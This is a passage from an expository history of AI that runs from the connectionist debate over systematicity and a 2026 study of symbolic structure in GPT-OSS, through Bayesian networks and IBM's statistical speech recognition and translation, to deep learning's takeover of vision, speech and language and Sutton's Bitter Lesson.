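The network can also recover the words. To find the subject of (3, 1, 4, −2), it multiplies each pair of numbers by the subject role, adds, and divides by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The first pair gives (3 + 1) / 2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), John. Using the object role instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 and (4 + 2) / 2 = 3, which is Mary. Recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a combination of the others. If a network squeezes many roles into too few numbers, it can often still recover the words, but only approximately.

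It's not obvious which half of the dilemma this falls under. The vector contains the structure of the sentence, but each of its four numbers mixes John with Mary. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts are therefore not really present. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the vector (2, 1) does not appear in (3, 1, 4, −2). They argued that parts that aren't there can't cause anything. They also pointed out that nothing forces a network to use tensor products.

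Smolensky took a middle position, holding that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only approximate them in practice, so the symbols are an approximate description rather than a fiction. Other researchers proposed their own structured networks. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge.

### From understanding to prediction

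In the following decades, networks grew enormously and researchers' goals for them changed. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) divides the movement at about 2010, when graphics processors began to make deep networks practical for many scientists.

Classical connectionists built models to find out what their theories implied. They meant the past-tense network to show that rule-like behaviour doesn't require a stored rule, and McClelland later wrote that a good fit to the data never proves that a model is the true explanation. Modern connectionists more often aim to predict brain activity or behaviour as accurately as possible. One researcher quoted by Guest and Martin defines understanding a phenomenon as, first of all, being able to predict all the explainable variation in the data.

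The difference matters for the argument with Fodor because a network that predicts very well may be as hard to understand as the brain. Pinker and Prince could count the small past-tense model's mistakes because its makers had published its answers, but even in a model that small, they found it hard to tell which parts were responsible for its successes. Guest and Martin add that many of today's models come from companies that keep their code and training data private.

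The division is only a rough one, and some recent work asks a classical question about a modern network.

### Looking for symbols inside language models

Smolensky wrote in 1990 that current learning methods didn't seem powerful enough for a network to learn to represent language by itself. He added that if one ever did, researchers would still have to explain how. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that explanation. Smolensky is a co-author, and the formula they test is his tensor product with an extra step that stretches, rotates and shifts the result.

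The researchers begin with a network not designed to use tensor products and choose a set of roles, such as "first from the left" or "adjective describing the object". They fit the word vectors, the role vectors and the extra step so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's internal vectors. Then they replace those internal vectors with the formula's output and run the rest of the network. If it still gives correct answers, the formula has captured the information needed for those answers.

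In all ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, the formula preserved at least 99.98% of the answers when each letter's role was its position from both ends. A formula that recorded only which letters were present did badly on the same test, as did one that used the neighbouring letters as roles, even though it had 729 roles to adjust rather than 21.

The main experiment used GPT-OSS, a language model from OpenAI whose weights are public, on six tasks:

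- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- working out what a short Python program returns
- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing past-tense sentences to the present
- turning statements into questions

The researchers replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input at all 25 layers. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed close to the model's own on every task, and the largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Under these roles, each word's vector holds information about that word and all earlier words, labelled by their place in the problem or sentence.

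A good fit alone doesn't prove that the model uses this structure, so McCoy and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the input. They subtracted the formula's vector for one word in one role and added the vector for another. If the model uses the structure, it should then answer as if given a different input.

| Edit | Expected effect | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | The answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
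| Move an adjective from object to subject | "The polite tourists" become "the polite economists" | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | The phrase describes the other noun | 89.2% |
| Move a letter between two lists in a Python program | The program returns a different list | 95.0% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the edits change what the model does as the formula predicts.

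Another test bears directly on systematicity. The researchers fitted the formula without certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, and then used it to predict their vectors. If a network stored "C in third place" as an indivisible item, the vectors for C in other places and for other letters in third place would not help with the prediction. The formula predicted the missing combinations far better than chance for nearly all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

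A short symbolic program could do all of these tasks perfectly. The study doesn't cover the less regular parts of language, where networks have their biggest advantage over symbolic methods. It also doesn't explain how a network builds these vectors or calculates with them. A model with well-structured representations can still make mistakes in a long plan.

### Which side does this favour?

The results count against the view that symbols are just a loose description of what networks do. If that were true, subtracting "polite, describing the object" and adding "polite, describing the subject" should not work 98% of the time. Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that something like parts and roles would matter. But the structure in GPT-OSS came from adjusting weights to fit data, as connectionists say such abilities do, and nobody built it in.

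McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's intermediate position, and one of their results supports it. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that a language model produces at the full stop. Given vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly. Given the formula's version of the same vectors, it reconstructed 96%, although it had never trained on them. The most likely explanation is that the model's vectors contain the structure with small deviations, which the formula removes. The deviations could be noise, or they could carry information about shades of meaning that a strict symbol system would lose.

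Neural networks still do not meet the demand that systematicity follow from their architecture. In the test with missing combinations, the researchers hid those combinations only from the formula, while the network had been free to learn them. When Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen hid combinations from the networks themselves in 2020, the results were much worse. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. This is very close to being able to think "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop structured representations only for combinations that appear in their training data.

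If so, language models could owe much of their systematicity to the enormous amount of text they learn from, written by people who already thought systematically. Children hear far less language, so the models' success doesn't rule out that children need some inborn structure to learn.

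## Probability replaces rules in reasoning, speech and translation, 1975–2010

From the mid-1970s, statistical models began to replace hand-written rules in expert reasoning, speech recognition and translation. These models were simpler than the neural networks that later did the same, and many of their probabilities came from counting how often things happened.

### Bayesian networks and explaining away

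MYCIN's certainty factors had avoided proper probability theory, partly because it seemed to need too many numbers. A complete table for 20 yes/no facts has more than a million entries. In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how to use far fewer. His Bayesian networks have an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and each yes/no variable needs only one probability for each combination of its direct causes. If no variable has more than three direct causes, 20 variables need at most 160 numbers.

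The standard example is a wet lawn. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, and a timer runs the sprinkler on 30% of nights whatever the weather. Either one soaks the grass, and dew wets it on 10% of the remaining nights. Over 1,000 nights, this gives:

| What happened | Nights | Mornings with wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 60 | 60 |
| Rain only | 140 | 140 |
| Sprinkler only | 240 | 240 |
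| Neither | 560 | 56 |

The probability that the sprinkler ran is 30% before anyone looks at the lawn. If the grass is wet, the probability rises to about 60%, because the sprinkler ran on 300 of the 496 wet mornings. If a neighbour then mentions that it rained, only the first two rows matter, and the probability falls back to 60 in 200, or 30%. This effect is called *explaining away*, because the rain accounts for the wet grass, which is then no longer evidence for the sprinkler. *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* gives a similar example, in which the probability drops from 0.4298 to 0.1945.

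Certainty factors can't reproduce this. A MYCIN-style program might have two rules, "if the grass is wet, the sprinkler ran (0.4)" and "if the grass is wet, it rained (0.3)". Learning that it rained doesn't affect the first rule, so the certainty that the sprinkler ran stays at 0.4. A third rule, "if it rained, the sprinkler didn't run", would lower that number, but the rule is false because the timer runs the sprinkler regardless of the weather. Rain is evidence about the sprinkler only once somebody sees that the grass is wet.

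The programmer could write a separate rule for each combination of facts, but every new cause, such as a burst pipe, would double the number of combinations. Chains of rules cause another problem. If we add the true rule "if the sprinkler ran, the grass is wet", a program given only the fact that the sprinkler ran will infer that the grass is wet and therefore that it probably rained.

MYCIN's creator, Shortliffe, later concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that belief networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

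Pearl kept a good deal of symbolic AI. A specialist can still draw the network and check it, and one inference procedure works on any subject, as in MYCIN. But he changed what the links mean. An arrow runs from cause to effect, but evidence can travel along it in both directions, and the numbers are real probabilities that a program can estimate from records. The drawback is that these networks can require a lot of computation. Pearl's original method gives exact answers quickly only if the network has no loops, and in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation is intractable in the worst case.

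### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM set up a speech recognition group in 1972. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company was worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed, and speech looked like a good way to use more. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, came from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. He treated speech as one of those channels. A speaker has a string of words W in mind, and a noisy process turns it into the sound A. The recogniser has to find the words that maximise

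P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say those words. The IBM group called the part that estimates this second probability the *language model*.

For the first factor, the group used *hidden Markov models*, which represent each word as a chain of states, roughly one per speech sound. At every time step the current state produces an acoustic symbol, and the model then either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the symbols as input.

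For example, "say" consists of the sounds *s* and *ay*, and "ace" has the same two in the opposite order. Suppose *s* produces a hiss with probability 0.9 and a tone with probability 0.1, while *ay* produces a hiss with probability 0.2 and a tone with probability 0.8. Staying on the same sound and moving to the next are equally likely. The recording is hiss, hiss, tone.

| Word | Possible states | Probability of the symbols |
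|---|---|---|
| say | s, s, ay | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 |
| say | s, ay, ay | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 |
| ace | ay, ay, s | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 |
| ace | ay, s, s | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.018 |

Every path also includes three choices between staying and moving on, which multiply its probability by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The path probabilities add up to 0.099 for "say" and 0.00275 for "ace", so the recording is 36 times as probable if the word was "say". IBM's early system labeled each hundredth of a second of sound with one of 200 symbols and estimated the probabilities from recordings.

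The second factor was harder to estimate. The group's first sentences came from an artificial grammar, so their probabilities were known exactly. In about 1978 the group moved to IBM's office correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. One of its linguists, Stan Petrick, told the others, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never did. Instead, the group counted *trigrams*, sequences of three words, and estimated the probability of each word from the two before it.

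Most possible trigrams never appear in a text collection, however large it is. In a later IBM collection of more than 75 million different trigrams, 71% occurred only once. A recogniser that gave unseen trigrams a probability of zero could never transcribe them correctly, so the group combined the trigram counts with counts for pairs and single words.

Suppose the sound fits both "sent two letters" and "sent too letters", and neither trigram is in the training text. "Letters" follows "two" 3% of the time, never follows "too", and makes up 0.05% of all words. If trigrams, pairs and single words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "letters" is

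- after "sent two": 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00905
- after "sent too": 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00005

This word alone favours "two" by 181 to 1, although the program has no concept of a number or a noun.

The resulting system, Tangora, ran at close to the speed of speech by 1984. Users had to pause between words, and the system needed separate training for each speaker. Jelinek gives no error rates for it. He considered Dragon, a system based on hidden Markov models, clearly the best to come out of ARPA's speech project of the 1970s. But he was hardly neutral, and the system that met the project's targets was a rival, Harpy.

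Jelinek's group was "sure" that a grammatical model would beat trigrams, and in 1987 it commissioned a large collection of English sentences with their structure marked by hand. The annotators were native speakers without linguistic training, because the group cared more about quantity than precision. People still supplied knowledge about language, but as labelled examples instead of rules.

### Learning to translate from parliamentary records

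In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translation. It treated every French sentence as an English one that a noisy channel had turned into French. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E that maximised P(F | E) × P(E). The first factor is higher when the words of E match the French, and the second is higher when E is good English.

The language model was good at ordering words. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990) jumbled the words of 38 short English sentences and used trigrams to put them back in order. They recovered 24 sentences exactly and another 8 with the meaning intact, while the failures included "In our missions research organization has two."

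The program needed translated text to learn the first factor. Canada's parliament publishes its debates, known as Hansard, in English and French. A program can match the sentences by length, but the records don't show which word translates which.

If the program knew the word matches, it could count them to get translation probabilities. If it knew the probabilities, it could work out the likely matches. It knows neither, so it starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps, a method called the *EM algorithm* (for expectation-maximisation). Here are two sentence pairs:

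- the house / la maison
- the flower / la fleur

At first every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word, with a probability of 1/3. Each French word is therefore split equally between the two English words in its pair. "The" gets half of *la* from each pair, half of *maison* and half of *fleur*, for totals of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Dividing each total by their sum gives the new probabilities for "the", which are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "House" gets half of *la* and half of *maison*, so its new probabilities are 0.5 each.

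In the second round, "house" has a stronger claim on *maison* than "the" does, by 0.5 to 0.25, so it gets two thirds of the word. The program recalculates the probabilities from these shares and carries on:

| Round | the → la | the → maison | house → la | house → maison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
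| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

This is much like explaining away. As "the" accounts for more of *la*, "house" is less likely to have produced it, which leaves "house" to account for *maison*.

This is essentially the first of five models in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993), and it ignores word order. The later models add the positions of words, the number of French words that each English word produces, and the tendency of phrases to move together. The researchers trained the models on 1,778,620 sentence pairs, starting with every French word equally likely as a translation of every English one. The program learned that "not" usually becomes two words, *ne* and *pas*. It also learned to put a French noun before an adjective that precedes it in English, without being given a rule for either.

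In the 1990 experiment, the model learned *bravo* as the most likely translation of "hear", with a probability of 0.992, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French speakers shout "Bravo!" The translation is correct for Hansard but would be wrong in almost any other text.

The first translations were poor. Brown and colleagues translated 73 new sentences using an English vocabulary of only 1,000 words, and judged 48% of the results reasonable. That figure is generous, since it includes 13 sentences that differed in meaning from the official translation. Only 22, or 30%, had the same meaning, and 27 were ungrammatical, such as "You need of the whole benefits available."

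### Shared tests and measured gains

Statistical methods suited a new way of funding research, though they were not yet clearly better. John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired a committee that persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop funding machine translation. In a 1969 letter, he compared speech researchers to "mad inventors" who built elaborate systems and learned nothing definite from them. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) says the letter did even more harm to the field than the committee's report.

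When Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA (ARPA's later name) in 1986, he needed to convince sceptics that it wouldn't repeat those mistakes. Every research group received the same training and test material, and a program scored the results by a method fixed in advance. Some researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel back in kindergarten. But newcomers could join without collecting their own data, and Wayne could show steady progress to the people who controlled the budget, even before he had a useful product.

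Jelinek's group already worked this way. It also encouraged others to share data, and IBM donated its matched Hansard sentences to researchers in 1989. Scored tests favoured methods that a program could tune on the training data and gave no credit for rules that people could read, though they didn't require anyone to use statistics.

Rule-based systems could still beat statistical ones. From 1992 the agency also tested translation, using human judges because no program could mark the results reliably. The judges rated how natural the English was (fluency) and how much of an expert translation's meaning it contained (adequacy), then answered questions about the text (comprehension). IBM's statistical system, Candide, competed with commercial French–English programs, which relied on hand-built dictionaries and rules. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from three 1994 papers: *The Candide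 System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues), *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell) and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara).

| Test | System | Fluency | Adequacy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Candide | .511 | .575 | not comparable |
| 1992 | Systran | .466 | .686 | not comparable |
| 1993 | Candide | .580 | .670 | .729 |
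| 1993 | Systran | .540 | .743 | .813 |
| January 1994 | Candide | .524 | .638 | .781 |
| January 1994 | XLT | .554 | .786 | .851 |

(The 1994 test converted ratings to scores differently, so Candide's apparent decline from 1993 may not be real.)

Candide's English was smoother than Systran's but conveyed less of the meaning, and in 1994 XLT scored higher than Candide on all three measures. Candide was trained mostly on parliamentary debate, which probably put it at a disadvantage because the 1993 and 1994 tests used news stories and articles about company mergers.

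Candide wasn't purely statistical by then either. Berger and colleagues had added steps that reduced French verbs to their basic forms, rearranged phrases and translated names and numbers by rule. In IBM's own tests, correct translations rose from 45 in 100 in 1992 to 62 in 1993, though the published figures don't show how much each change contributed. Hovy (1994) notes that some newer components of Pangloss, the project's mainly symbolic system, were more statistical. Commercial translation took longer to move to statistical methods. Google's translation service used Systran for many languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system.

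### How the field changed its mind

In March 1988 an anonymous reviewer for COLING, a leading conference on language and computing, recommended rejecting the IBM group's first translation paper. "The crude force of computers is not science," the reviewer wrote. COLING still published a paper by the group that year, and in 1990 Jelinek gave a keynote at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

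In 1996 the linguist Steve Abney wrote that statistical methods had gone from virtually unknown to "a fundamental given" within ten years. He joked that anyone who couldn't at least use the terminology might be mistaken for kitchen staff at the ACL banquet. Bob Moore and Jelinek independently surveyed papers at ACL meetings and found the same shift. Kenneth Church plotted their results together in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) and called the change striking and no longer controversial.

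Liberman recalls suggesting to Church in the late 1970s that he add probabilities to the grammar in his thesis. Church refused, quoting one of his professors at MIT's AI laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." But in the 1980s Church became a leading advocate of statistical methods, though he later worried that students were no longer learning the older arguments.

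### Chomsky's objection and Norvig's reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky maintained his 1957 objection to statistical models of grammar. He had compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the first is grammatical, but he argued that a statistical model would have to treat both as equally remote from English because neither had ever occurred in it.

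This is wrong about statistical models in general, because mixing in other counts gives unseen sentences different probabilities. Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, reports that Fernando Pereira trained a model on newspaper text that made the first sentence 200,000 times as probable as the second. Norvig, then director of research at Google, repeated the test with a cruder model and books published before 1955, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

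Another of Chomsky's objections is stronger. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", the verb has to agree with "she", and a speaker can add as many "evers" as they like. A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't capture this agreement. Norvig accepts this but points out that the objection applies only to models of word sequences. Other statistical models attach probabilities to the branches of a grammatical tree, where the subject and verb can be close together however many words separate them.

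At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky made a broader objection. He said that success in this research had a new meaning, "approximating unanalyzed data". A model might predict what people say very accurately without explaining why language works as it does.

Norvig replied that accurate description has always been a large part of science, and that engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is partly right. He reviewed recent issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than insight, though he admitted that he might be biased. His better argument is that Chomsky concentrates on speakers, who know what they mean, whereas listeners have to work out the most likely meaning of a noisy and ambiguous signal, which is a problem of probability.

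Norvig also gives an example that helps Chomsky more than he seems to intend. If each US Supreme Court justice shakes hands with every other, a table can list the right number of handshakes for any number of justices from 0 to 9, and the formula n(n − 1)/2 gives the same numbers. Norvig calls these the same theory but concedes that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a tenth justice, for which the formula gives 45 and the table has no entry. So prediction and explanation are different, as Chomsky says. But that is not an argument against probability, since the network for the wet lawn is entirely probabilistic and still explains why news of rain makes the sprinkler less likely.

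## How deep learning took over vision and language, 2012–2026

By 2010 most speech recognisers and image classifiers learned from data, as did Google's translation service, so the neural networks that took over after 2012 mostly replaced other statistical systems. Researchers call the new approach *deep learning* because the networks have many layers.

The older statistical systems still contained a lot of human design. People chose the *features*, which are the measurements a program makes, such as Graham's word pairs. Training then set how much each feature counted, whereas a hand-written rule determines the answer itself. A deep network learns its own features from pixels, sounds or words.

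| Task | Early hand-written rules | Statistical system before deep learning | What people still designed in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | match edges to geometric shapes | classifier trained on labelled photographs | measurements of each patch of the picture |
| Speech | grammars and pronunciation rules | hidden Markov models | list of speech sounds, pronunciation dictionary |
| Translation | dictionaries and grammar rules | counts of translated phrases | the separate steps and scores |
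| Parsing | grammars written by linguists | parsers trained on hand-marked sentences | combinations of words to check |
| Question answering | templates for database queries | weighted scores for candidate answers | question types and tests of evidence |

### Images

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in labelling photographs. In 2012 the teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, then tested them on new photographs. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and its *top-5 error* was the percentage of photographs for which all five were wrong.

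Many of the older systems used a feature called SIFT. They divided a small patch of the photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and measured how strongly the brightness changed in each of eight directions in each square, which gave 128 numbers. They then condensed the numbers from thousands of patches into one long vector and scored each category with a weighted sum, much like Graham's. Only the weights in this sum were learned from the labels.

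*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new preface, describes the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The network took the pixels' colour values as input, had eight layers and 60 million weights, and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards.

Five of the layers use *convolution*, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Suppose a row of pixels has brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the next. The results are 0, 0, 7, 0, so the filter responds where dark meets light. If the edge moves, the response moves with it. A programmer could write this filter by hand, but in the network, training sets the weights. Later layers combine the responses into detectors for larger patterns.

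Convolution also reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 34,848 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 units had its own weight for each of the 150,528 input values, the layer would need almost 44 billion.

The network's top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The 15.3% entry had trained on extra pictures. With only the standard data, the error was 16.4%, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a history of the contest. That was still almost ten points lower than the error of the runner-up, a system that many specialists had spent years refining.

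The basic design dated from the 1980s, when Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues say it took so long to succeed because researchers had too little labelled data and far too little computing power. They also recall that a leading vision conference had recently rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network provided no insight into how to design a vision system.

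Opinion changed quickly. The vast majority of entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks, and the winning error fell to 11.7%. It reached 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The textbook credits the 2015 winner as the first to beat the human error rate of about 5%, but *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) had already reported 4.94% that February, against 5.1% for a trained human annotator. The researchers warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Many human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as the contest's 120 dog breeds, or from not knowing that a category existed.

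A program can now recognise a category without training on labelled examples of it. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on pictures paired with text to give a picture and its description similar vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". If the photograph's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the cat phrase's is (0.8, 0.6) and the dog phrase's is (1, 0), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.96 for the cat and 0.6 for the dog, so CLIP chooses "cat". *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the top answer from a version of CLIP is correct for 77% of ImageNet's validation pictures, and for 87% on a set with cleaner labels.

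General-purpose models also take pictures as input. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested several on 24 visual tasks, including counting points and completing jigsaws. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the standard problems to 80.6% on problems that differed from them. Claude Opus 5.5's fell further, from 71.3% to 48.7%.

### Speech

After IBM's early work, the standard way to connect sounds to the states of a hidden Markov model was a *Gaussian mixture*, a set of overlapping bell curves. Researchers had tried neural networks for this job more than 20 years before *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014), which explains that limited computing power and data held them back.

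Deep learning at first replaced only this component. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network but kept the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary. Using the same 309 hours of training speech, they cut the word error rate on one set of recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words per 100 words spoken.

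*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described a network that turned sound into letters without the list of speech sounds that earlier systems used. It reported a 16.0% error rate on the whole of Switchboard, a standard test of phone conversations.

The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which slice of sound belongs to which letter. It isn't even clear what the question means for the silent "k" in "knife". Deep Speech used a method in which the network outputs a letter or a blank for every slice. The program then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. With three slices, the word "at" can come out in five ways, writing a blank as "–":

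aat, att, at–, a–t, –at

Training raises the total probability of all five. A blank between two identical letters keeps them apart, so the program can still spell "see".

Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues estimate in *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) that deep learning cut word errors by more than half in a decade. In 2016 Microsoft claimed to match human transcribers on the easier part of Switchboard, a test of recorded phone conversations, with a word error rate of about 5.9%, though IBM measured the human rate at 5.1% the following year.

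By 2026 speech recognisers used several designs. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which compares them, listed 86 models in March 2026. Some still use the letter-and-blank method. The newest group, according to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), converts sound into vectors and passes them to a language model already trained on text. That model does the job that trigram counts did in IBM's system.

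### Translation

The statistical translation systems of the 2000s extended the IBM approach from words to short phrases. They counted how often one phrase was translated as another, then combined these counts with separate scores for good English and for changes in word order.

In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues at Google trained one network to turn an English sentence into vectors and another to produce French from them. On a standard test, their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. The lead was small, but their system had no table of phrase translations and no rules for word order.

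Another group added *attention* that year, which lets the network draw on the whole source sentence for each word it produces. The network gives every source word a weight and takes a weighted average of their vectors. When translating *la maison blanche*, it might produce "white" with weights of 0.05 on *la*, 0.15 on *maison* and 0.80 on *blanche*. For "house", most of the weight would move to *maison*. The network learns how to set the weights by training on translated sentences.

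Google began replacing its phrase-based translation system in 2016, after human raters found that the new one made 60% fewer errors on average. The test used isolated, simple sentences, and the improvement would probably have been smaller on difficult documents. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the *transformer*, a network built mainly from attention, and most language models now use it.

General language models have since overtaken the dedicated translation networks. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that the 2025 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest, used harder source texts and professional annotators, most of whom marked the errors in each translation. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task,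 and that Gemini 2.5 had the most wins.

In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a series of candidate translations. A language model then compares them in pairs, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Scoring has changed too. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from Cohere, found that older automatic scores no longer followed human judgement well, and used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead. This is convenient, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the translations.

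### Parsing and question answering

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "She saw the man with the telescope", the telescope may belong to the man or be what she looked through. A hand-written grammar allows both readings but doesn't show which is more likely. From the 1990s, statistical parsers learned which readings were more likely from newspaper sentences whose structure people had marked by hand. Their designers still had to choose what the parser should check, for example whether the current verb is "saw" and the next word is a preposition. This produced millions of these checks, called features, most of which rarely applied.

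Danqi Chen and Christopher Manning replaced those features with learned vectors in 2014. Their small network linked 92.2% of words to the right partner in the sentence, about two points more than comparable parsers, and it was faster. In 2026 most systems that translate or answer questions have no separate parsing step. Linguists still use parsers to study grammar.

Question answering also depended on long chains of components. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, analysed each question partly with hand-written rules, searched for candidate answers and scored them with more than 100 techniques. It learned how much weight to give each score during training.

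In a later test, SQuAD, models had to find the words in a passage that answer a question. In 2016 a statistical model with hand-designed features scored 51.0 out of 100. Two years later Google's BERT scored 93.2, while people scored 91.2. BERT had first learned to fill in missing words in more than three billion words of text, and then needed only brief training on the questions. But a model could score well on SQuAD and still be easily misled. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the passages, and the average score of 16 earlier models fell from 75 to 36.

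Today a user can ask a language model the question directly, and it answers from what it learned in training or searches the web first. The same model can translate the answer.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, thought the history had a simple moral. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, uses chess, Go, speech recognition and vision as his cases. In each, researchers tried to build in what people know about the subject, and they eventually lost to methods that relied on far more computation. He infers a general pattern:

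1. AI researchers often try to build human knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps at first, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress stops, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

He argues that this happens because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. He concludes that they should build in only general methods that can discover knowledge on their own.

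People often cite the essay against symbolic AI, but one of its two winning methods is search, which comes straight from the symbolic tradition. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive game-tree search. Sutton's dividing line therefore cuts across the usual one. (Cyc isn't one of his cases, but it shows where hand-written knowledge belongs.)

| | Depends on built-in knowledge | Improves with more computation |
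|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Cyc's facts and rules | game-tree search |
| Statistical | SIFT features | training deep networks |

Sutton's cases are stronger than his inference from step 3 to a general law. He chose four subjects in which a program can get a clear score and practise on plenty of data or games. He also oversimplifies one of the cases. He counts DARPA's speech contest of the 1970s as a win for statistical methods, but the Harpy system, which met the contest's targets, relied on hand-built knowledge of grammar and pronunciation.

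Generality is not enough either. The General Problem Solver and resolution were very general, but faster computers did little to help them against the combinatorial explosion. The lesson holds where more computation steadily improves results. Krizhevsky and colleagues claim more narrowly that, given enough data and computation, learning beats programming on complicated tasks that combine many noisy clues. Recognizing photographs and speech fits that description very well, but the claim is no reason to learn the tax code from examples.

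### Brooks's reply, and what has happened since

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that human ingenuity has just moved to other parts of the work. For example, people designed convolution to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture, and learning to do this from scratch would take far more computation.

He was right about the networks of 2019, but in 2020 Google researchers published the Vision Transformer, which has little built-in knowledge of images. It cuts a picture into squares and treats them much like words in a sentence. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, but better after training first on about 300 million. Built-in knowledge still helped when data was limited, but with enough data the network could learn what people had previously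 built in, as Sutton would expect.

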